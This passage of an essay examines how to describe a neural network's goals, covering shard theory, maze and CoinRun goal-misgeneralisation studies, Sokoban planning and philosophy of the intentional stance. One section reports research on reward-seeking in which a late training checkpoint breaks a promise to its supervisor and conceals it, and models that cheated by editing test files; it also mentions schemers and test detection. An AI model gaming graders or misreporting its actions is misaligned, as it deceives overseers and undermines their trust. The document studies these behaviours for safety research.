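Belrose and Pope also argue that a network could contain an explicit objective that describes its behaviour badly. They imagine a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes a set of plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. This system fits the definition of an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, and its objective can be stated briefly as minimising the chance of a lawsuit.

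If N is small, however, the chosen plan will be much like what the language model would have produced anyway. Choosing the best of 1,024 plans supplies only 10 bits of optimisation, while a 500-word plan takes 5,000 bits to state, so nearly all of the plan's content comes from the language model.

If N is enormous, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes. It might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never perform the surgery. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all operations, even though that would prevent lawsuits. The classifier has learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in past records, and mentions of cleaning would lower its estimate more than blackmail would.

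The example shows that a system's inner objective can be a poor description of the system, but another short description may do better. "It proposes ordinary operation plans and avoids those that resemble plans that led to lawsuits" is 15 words and would probably work well for small N. For very large N, a reader would need to know the classifier's particular mistakes. The example also depends on the classifier understanding lawsuits only shallowly. A system that predicted each plan's consequences in detail and scored them might well choose blackmail.

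In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described human values as having a similar structure. People have tendencies that determine which plans occur to them, and preferences they use to compare those plans. A person wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that throws her body out of the building would also get her out, but it doesn't normally come to mind, so the person never has to reject it. A list of that person's preferences among the plans they considered would leave this tendency out.

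### A network with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for several goals in one trained network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. At each step it received an image of the maze and either moved in one of four directions or stayed still. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were nearly the same.

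When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − w₃d₃))

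Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. The fitted weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive, so the network was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always predicting "cheese" would have been correct for 71.4%.

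The effect of d₃ is surprising because the network can't walk through walls, so the straight-line distance doesn't affect how far it has to walk. Mini and colleagues infer that being visually close to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, much as seeing a pouch activates the juice shard. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out d₃ lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. Of thirteen networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes, three showed no such effect and one showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

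Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations. About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, activations were high at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels probably carry a little other information too.

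The researchers could redirect the network by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. When they set an activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The network therefore seems to have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

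In another experiment, the researchers calculated how the network's activations in a maze changed when the maze contained cheese. Subtracting this difference, the cheese vector, made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

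Turner, who supervised the study, later described it as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards. The study does show that neither "it seeks cheese" nor "it goes to the corner" is a complete description. But the behaviour could still come from a single goal with a trade-off, as when a shopper has a favourite bakery but won't walk too far to reach it. The cheese channels are better evidence of a separate cheese-seeking part, since editing them predictably changes where the agent goes. However, the researchers did not identify corresponding channels for the corner.

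### Planning in Sokoban

Studies of a network that plays Sokoban have found something closer to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) showed that a network trained by reinforcement learning represented a plan in its activations. Changing the activations that encoded a box's future path changed where the network pushed it. But the study found no mechanism for comparing plans.

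Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found such a mechanism in the same network (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They inspected its 96 channels and labelled 59 of them *path channels*. A high value at a square in a path channel generally means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a certain direction. Erasing the information that these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

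The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and remove it. If two paths compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. In a puzzle with two equally good paths, both were active at first, and then only one stayed active. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both paths stayed active.

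Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act as agents exist. They liken the activations in the path channels to a learned value function, which evaluates possible moves. This value function differs from the reward that trained the network. The reward penalized every step by 0.1, but the path channels don't represent the length of a path. The network prefers short paths because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

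Some of the network's preferences are therefore not in anything that looks like a stored goal. A person who found the value function and put it into words might write "push the boxes onto the targets" and miss the preference for short paths, which comes from the way the search works. In Carlsmith's terms, the goal and the machinery that pursues it are partly mixed together, even in a network with a single well-defined task. Still, "It pushes the boxes onto the targets by short routes" would be a short and fairly accurate description.

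The Sokoban results are weaker evidence about whether a network's goals are unified. The maze experiments separated the cheese from the corner, which had always gone together in training. Sokoban levels mark the targets clearly in both training and testing, so a network with one goal could play them the same way as a network with several overlapping goals.

### Objections to shard theory

Critics complain that shard theory is too vague to predict much. One sympathetic critic pointed out in December 2022 that it had no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding shards in a network, and no specific account of how their bids combine into an action. Turner and Pope had argued that the theory does rule some things out, such as people becoming timid near tall sunflowers, because nothing in their past would have reinforced timidity there. But a reader replied that sunflowers might remind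 people of nature and other calm, pleasant things, so an inventive theorist could perhaps explain the timidity. The maze study was a better test, because the network might have pursued only one destination.

Another objection is that a system needs a general ability to pursue goals if it is to adapt to new tasks and obstacles. People want AI systems that can adapt in this way, and Carlsmith considers this one of the strongest reasons to expect systems that reason explicitly about means and ends. The maze network was trained on a single kind of task, so it is weak evidence about an assistant trained on thousands. The critic from 2022 added that as the range of tasks grows, fewer features accompany reward in all of them, which should increasingly favour agents that pursue reward itself.

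However, Carlsmith notes that even very advanced systems will have limited resources and train on a limited range of environments, so he expects some local habits to remain. A system that can reason generally also need not have a single goal. In shard theory, many shards can influence which plans the same planner chooses, and a better planner would serve all of them.

Shards might also merge as an agent becomes more intelligent and reflects on its values. A person who is wary of strange noises in the forest at night may come to see this wariness as part of a broader aim, such as avoiding death, and pursue that aim in situations no earlier habit covered. Some critics expect this process to continue until a single goal guides everything the agent does. At least one proponent agrees that many agents made of shards would eventually maximise a single utility function, but considers this a mild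 claim, because each agent's existing values would determine what its function contained.

The merged goal might not be any shorter to describe. If shards settle on a common policy by bargaining, the policy has to satisfy each shard in the contexts where that shard is active, so its description may need a separate clause for each one. The bargain doesn't determine what the agent does when no shard is active. The description would be shorter if a few shards took over. For example, a shard for staying healthy might keep a person out of candy stores. The candy shard would then gradually lose influence because nothing would reinforce it.

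### Describing when each habit applies

A patchwork can still have a short description if a simple rule determines which part is active. The table below shows the description-length calculation for the maze network's choices. The accuracy figures come from Mini and colleagues, who also tried regressions with one distance and with six. The rule lengths are rough guesses, at 10 bits a word, and the calculation assigns the same confidence to all of a rule's predictions. With no description, the 5,239 choices would take 5,239 bits.

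| Description | Accuracy | Bits to state it | Bits per choice | Total for 5,239 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It goes to the cheese" | 71.4% | 50 | 0.863 | 4,574 |
| Rule with one distance | 77.5% | 200 | 0.769 | 4,230 |
| Rule with three distances | 82.4% | 400 | 0.671 | 3,917 |
| Rule with six distances | 84.1% | 700 | 0.632 | 4,011 |

The rule with three distances gives the shortest total, though the rule with six would give a shorter one after about 7,600 choices. Both are tiny compared with the 56 million bits needed to store the network's 3.5 million weights at 16 bits each. The mazes have no loops, so a reader who knows where the network is going can usually work out its whole route. But the rule gets more than one choice in six wrong, and in some mazes the network reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

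Someone who knew how the network was trained might have guessed both destinations without any experiments, since the cheese and the corner reliably accompanied reward. Shard theory suggests that, in general, a network will pursue something again in situations like those where pursuing it earned reward. That description is short, but using it requires a record of what happened in training.

For a network with many shards, the description's length would depend on how the shards interact. Suppose there are 100 shards and any two can conflict. If each has a strength that depends on the situation, and the strongest determines what the network does, the description needs 100 rules, one per shard. At 400 bits each, these would take 40,000 bits, about a ninth of the length of Claude's constitution. If every pair needs its own rule, the 4,950 rules would take almost 2 million bits. The maze network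 gives mixed evidence about which case is more realistic. The cheese and corner edits worked together without interfering, as they would if each destination had its own strength. But adding the cheese vector had no effect, so the strengths don't simply add up.

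## Can behaviour show which goal a network has?

During the maze network's training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so nobody watching the training could have told whether the network was pursuing the cheese or the corner. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using the example of a frog, which catches the same flies whether it aims at flies or at small black dots. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor calls the question of what the frog is snapping at the *disjunction problem*.

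The name comes from a version about mistakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by Fodor. Suppose a person's brain enters a certain state when they see a dog, and also when they see a fox in poor light. If the state means "dog", the person has made a mistake about the fox, but if it means "dog or fox", they haven't. The state has the same causes on either reading, so listing them doesn't show which reading is right.

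If a frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, that doesn't settle which goal it has. It may be aiming at dots, or it may be aiming at flies and have mistaken the pellet for one.

Fodor argues that evolution doesn't settle it either, and contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. Even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices are exactly the ones with elaborate roots, she selects them for their price because price is what she has in mind, whereas natural selection has no intentions. Developers have intentions, as the grandmother does, but these determine only what they were selecting for, not which goal the network ended up with.

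### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created the same ambiguity in a video game. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well.

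The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

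An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The description "it collects the coin" would have been right in most levels, although the coin had little or no influence on where the agent went.

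Some philosophers think causal history can reveal more than Fodor allows. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives this as the standard reply to Fodor, but adds that it doesn't fully settle the frog's case, because detecting small dark things and getting food both contributed to the frog's survival. The coin game has the same structure, because touching the coin triggered the reward and going right led the agent to the coin.

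When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and more variety in its position helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could learn to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost 20%. An agent that sought coins only in the places where it had met them before would have done equally well in training, but the agents apparently learned a rule that can be stated in three words, "collect the coin".

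Variety was less effective in Langosco and colleagues' maze, where agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces the problem by favouring training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that only goes right falls short when the coin is somewhere else, so this method tends to pick levels that distinguish going right from getting the coin. Choosing the levels where the agent gets the least reward can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent.

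### Which wrong goal?

With the coin ruled out, several goals still fitted everything the agent had done, including "go right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore made levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have concluded that it was to get to the wall, and would have expected the agent to stop there.

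Other agents generalised in ways that would have been hard to guess. One that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned reward for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in a corner of the screen. The short description "it collects keys and sometimes visits chests" covers most of this behaviour, but few people would have preferred it to "it opens chests" before the ratio of keys to chests changed.

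Behaviour can at least provide evidence that an agent has some goal. Langosco and colleagues compared two assumptions about an agent moving through a small grid. The first is that the agent is heading for a particular square, and the second is only that it follows some rule for choosing moves. They scored each assumption by −log of the probability it gives to the agent's path, the same measure of description length used earlier. For an agent that went to the place where its goal used to be, the description length was 14.1 with a destination and 30 without. For one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere, the lengths were 72 and 69, so assuming a destination didn't help. Identifying *which* goal an agent has also requires judging how likely each candidate was before seeing the behaviour.

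### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions can fit the behaviour, even if the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its whole policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then does equally well. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones, which gives a usable answer but doesn't prove that the agent has that reward function.

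Watching an optimal agent in many environments removes much of the ambiguity about its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this isn't enough if the agent may be irrational. They were writing about people, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce π whatever R is.

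Suppose the coin agent reaches a fork where it can turn towards the coin or continue right, and it always continues right. The table applies three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy. It also includes an agent whose goal is the coin but that fails to recognise it away from the wall, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention.

| Planner | Reward for going right | Reward for getting the coin | What the agent does |
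|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Goes right |
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Goes right |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Goes right |
| Seeks reward but doesn't recognise the coin | 0 | 1 | Goes right |

The agent with zero rewards has no goal. The one with a reward of 1 for going right has the same kind of objective as the bottle cap, which gives a point for whatever it does and none for anything else. The one with a reward of −1 for going right has the goal of avoiding that action, but it always chooses the action with the lowest reward. All three go right at the fork, so repeating the test would never distinguish them.

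Most people would reject the agent that hates what it does as needlessly complicated. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude it. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. It can then turn the policy into any of their three constructed pairs in a few more simple steps. For every pair (p, R) that fits, therefore,

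K(constructed pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of those few steps in an ordinary programming language. The constructed pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Similarly, a program can reverse both the planner and the reward function with two minus signs, so "it wants R" is hardly any simpler than "it wants the opposite of R and plans backwards".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is longer than the constructed ones. For a human, it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The ambiguity could cause large losses when a system tries to serve such an agent.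 Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour would make the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The ambiguity does little harm when the aim is to predict the agent as it is now. All four pairs in the table predict the same action, and "it goes right" states that prediction in three words. The theorem doesn't rule out compact descriptions either, since the constructed pairs are short whenever the policy has a short description. But the pairs differ in what they predict if someone changes the agent. If its developers improved its vision, an agent that wanted the coin would start turning aside at the fork, while one that wanted to go right would keep going right. Developers often train their models further, so this difference could matter even to a reader who cares only about prediction.

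Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People share many of these assumptions. The sentence "it wants to go right" describes only a reward, and readers assume a competent planner without thinking about it. That assumption usually works when the sentence is about a person, but it could lead to bad predictions about a network with unfamiliar blind spots.

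### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A grader is an automatic process that scores a language model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

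The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and style guides. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead might not have worked, because capable models can recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. About 4,600 documents described what the grader preferred, and roughly as many described the opposite preference of another party, which was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU law. The researchers left out examples of AI models acting on these preferences, so that the trained models couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

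Describing only one party's preference had failed in early experiments. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy the grader preferred single quotation marks, for example, and users preferred double. In the other copy these preferences were reversed. If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses mainly single quotation marks, then

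Δ = logit R(grader wants single, users want double) − logit R(grader wants double, users want single),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sided with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. In most comparisons, Δ correctly showed which party a version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to how that version was made, and note that it still favoured users more than the original model did. Differences in Δ between models are therefore probably more reliable than any single value.

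They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party it was set against. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tasks, including a set of longer programming exercises.

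The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise, with Δ calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Δ |
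|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted in its reasoning that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader would run unit tests. It broke the promise without admitting it. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report, gave similar results.

These figures show that a description can become more accurate as training continues. With equal numbers of trials from both conditions, "it does what it believes the grader rewards" correctly predicts 58% of the early checkpoint's choices and 89% of the late checkpoint's. "It keeps its promises" is more accurate for the early checkpoint, at 68%, but falls to 52% for the late one.

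The evidence comes from a single training run, and vigji did not find such an effect in Olmo 3. Later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing the documents, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. They found further support in two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short Python problems, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points respectively.

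Even a large Δ doesn't identify a single goal, because fitness-seekers and schemers would both follow the grader in these tests.

### Do rare situations matter?

Belrose and Pope think that ambiguities like the frog's are mostly harmless. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they reply to Fodor that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than producing frogs that aim at flies and nothing else. They think training, too, only has to produce a network that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, and that such a network is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

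The coin experiments partly support this view, since varying a small share of the levels was enough for agents to learn to pursue the coin. And if two descriptions of a network disagree only about situations that never come up, a reader can use the shorter one.

A situation that is rare for each user may still occur many times across all users. Suppose two descriptions of an assistant predict different behaviour in one conversation in a million. An auditor who samples 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing such a case, but a billion conversations would include about a thousand. People who want to misuse the assistant may also look for these cases. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

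Varied training is also less likely to distinguish a model that follows developers' intentions from one that follows the grader's judgement. Moving the coin works because an agent that only goes right then gets less reward. But a model that follows the grader can get full reward in every situation that developers add to training, if it correctly predicts the grader's judgements. Højmark and colleagues expect the two models to behave most differently when there is no grader, when the grader is flawed, or when it no longer has any power over the model. Those are the situations in which developers would find it hardest to notice or correct bad behaviour.

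Belrose and Pope's standard therefore works best for situations that someone has tested or can easily check. In other situations, a description that has been right so far may be a poor guide. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. A verbal description can include the same limit. Adding "in graded coding tasks" to "it does what it believes the grader rewards" takes only four words, or 40 bits, and avoids a prediction about ordinary conversations, which the experiment didn't cover.

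## If a goal is an interpretation, can it still be right or wrong?

When several goals fit everything a network does, there may be no further fact about which one it has. Some philosophers accept this, and think that attributing a goal to something is a way of interpreting it, which people do because it helps them predict what will happen. Most of these philosophers still think that some goals are better interpretations than others.

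### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, a person uses the laws of physics to trace signals through the machine, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables. From the *design stance*, a person who knows the program works through its instructions and assumes that every part functions properly. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent can still take the *intentional stance* by assuming that the computer has certain information and goals, such as checkmate, and working out the most rational move.

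Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and desire, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. This is why a short sentence about a goal lets people predict so much. Someone who hears that a mouse wants cheese and fears cats can predict its behaviour in many different rooms, because they can work out what the mouse would believe about each room.

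The intentional stance seems to work on anything, however. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented beliefs to match. For a chess program, though, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

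He also considers Martians who can predict what every particle in a human body will do, and so don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they saw that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a real pattern. How well the intentional stance works doesn't depend on whether people choose to adopt it.

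### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test for whether a pattern is real. He imagines sending someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular black bars, the sender can use fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

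Suppose the rule takes 12 words, or 120 bits at the rate used earlier. If nine dots break it, identifying each takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take about 210 bits together. If random noise has changed a quarter of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits. The total is then about 850, slightly less than the 900 needed to list every dot without the rule. If noise has changed half of the dots, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett includes a picture like this last one. The same program drew all his pictures, but he thinks it is close to a contradiction to say that a pattern is there when nothing could detect it.

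The same description-length calculation applies to goals. "It wants to be helpful" picks out a real pattern if stating it and correcting its errors takes fewer bits than recording the network's behaviour. But the lectern example shows that compression isn't quite enough to justify attributing a goal. "It stays where it is" also compresses the lectern's behaviour, and is shorter than the story about civilisation. A goal attribution should therefore also compress behaviour better than the best description that doesn't mention a goal.

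Predicting a system's behavior from its goal can take far less computation than predicting it from its underlying rules. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of moving shapes. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. An observer who knew that it was playing chess could just look for a good move. But the observer would first need a scheme for reading the shapes as chess moves, and that scheme adds to the length of the description. People who read an assistant's answers in English already have most of the scheme they need, because they know the language.

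Dennett thinks a pattern can be real even if another is more accurate. In his example, Jones bets on a series of dots using a simple rule that makes many errors. Brown finds some order in those errors and makes fewer mistakes, but has to work much harder. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones is getting rich from it. Similarly, the 20-word sentence and the 500-word document compared earlier both describe real patterns when there are 100,000 choices, but with only 1,000 choices, just the sentence does.

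It is less clear whether this amounts to realism about goals. Fodor and Lepore report in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* that in 1987 Dennett described an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although people can hardly do without talking about them. In 1991 Dennett called his position a mild realism, but left others to decide whether the label was useful.

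### Two good interpretations that disagree

W. V. Quine argued that two translation manuals for a language could fit everything its speakers do and still differ, with no fact about which is right. He compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into the same elephant shape, although their twigs and branches differ. Two networks with the same behaviour but different weights might be like these bushes, in which case a sentence about their goal would describe only their shared behaviour.

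Donald Davidson accepted Quine's thesis but thought it harmless. He compared it to temperature, which is real even though the same temperature can be written as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. If he was right, "it seeks approval" and "it avoids disapproval" might describe the same disposition in different terms, and asking which is the network's real goal would be pointless.

Dennett thinks the problem goes deeper, because two good interpretations can make different predictions. Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella, and both are usually right. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right about something very important, but Jones may have been right just as often about other things, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. Each treats his own errors as noise. Dennett argues that both patterns are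 then equally real, and nothing further settles which one describes her actual beliefs. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if defending it requires claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil.

This kind of disagreement would matter a lot in a safety audit. Two descriptions that each predict 98% of a network's yes/no choices can disagree about up to 4% of them, and those could include the dangerous ones. Unlike Brown and Jones, auditors can copy the network and put the copy in the disputed situation as often as they like. That settles what the network does there, provided someone thinks of the situation and the network doesn't behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

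### Must the goal also be inside?

As Dennett presents Fodor's position, beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists in the brain, as something like sentences in an inner language, so successful prediction isn't enough. The pattern in the brain is free of noise, and slips and other accidents add noise to the behaviour. On this view, "it wants the coin" is true of a network only if the network represents the coin and that representation functions as a goal. If it does, a short sentence could state the goal exactly, even though it predicted the behaviour imperfectly.

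The choice between these views matters for the Sokoban network's preference for short routes. The preference is a real pattern by Dennett's test, but by Fodor's it probably isn't a desire, because nothing in the network seems to represent a route's length.

Dennett distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the intentional stance finds a real pattern in behaviour, and he considered this beyond doubt for people. The second is that a similar pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some version of the second claim to prove correct, mainly because nobody had thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possible situations, but he insisted that it needed separate evidence.

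A process can also produce a clear pattern without containing a rule for it. Dennett made a picture in which black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program then repeatedly chose a small group of neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspect that language has a similar effect on beliefs and desires, because words are discrete and make vague states look definite. In his 1981 paper, Dennett imagines a diner ordering baked beans and the waiter asking how many. The diner never wanted a particular number. A sentence that names a network's goal might be too precise in the same way.

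Churchland went further and defended *eliminativism*, the view that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory. He expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop using these terms, except perhaps in daily life. Applied to networks, the view is that "it wants to be helpful" is a stopgap until researchers have better concepts, which may be mathematical and hard to put into ordinary words. Dennett agrees that a lower-level description will predict more. But people will adopt a replacement only if it is also reasonably easy to use. Neither a complete physical description nor a list of a billion weights would be.

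### Logging a system's goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to look for *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs and goals, in a system's internal workings. These are attitudes towards propositions, which can be true or false. Researchers need to find whole propositions and not just concepts, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to find the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that expects an earthquake is very different from one that aims to cause one.

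Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then the goal of making that move. He traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson had allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Nobody could have all the facts about Karl's brain, but researchers can know nearly everything about a network's weights, activations and training.

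A successful log might still be very long. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes "it is raining or the moon is cheese" and endlessly many similar claims, so Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes. Even that record would grow with every move, and it would yield a compact description only if a few recurring goals explained the rest. Chalmers also allows for attitudes that no existing sentence expresses, which would require new notation.

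Current methods work better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But it didn't supply the name "Eiffel Tower" when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, researchers could tell from the activations whether a square held a black tile, and changing those activations changed the network's moves. They could check their readings against the board. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to check readings of goals, because researchers would need independent information about what the goals are.

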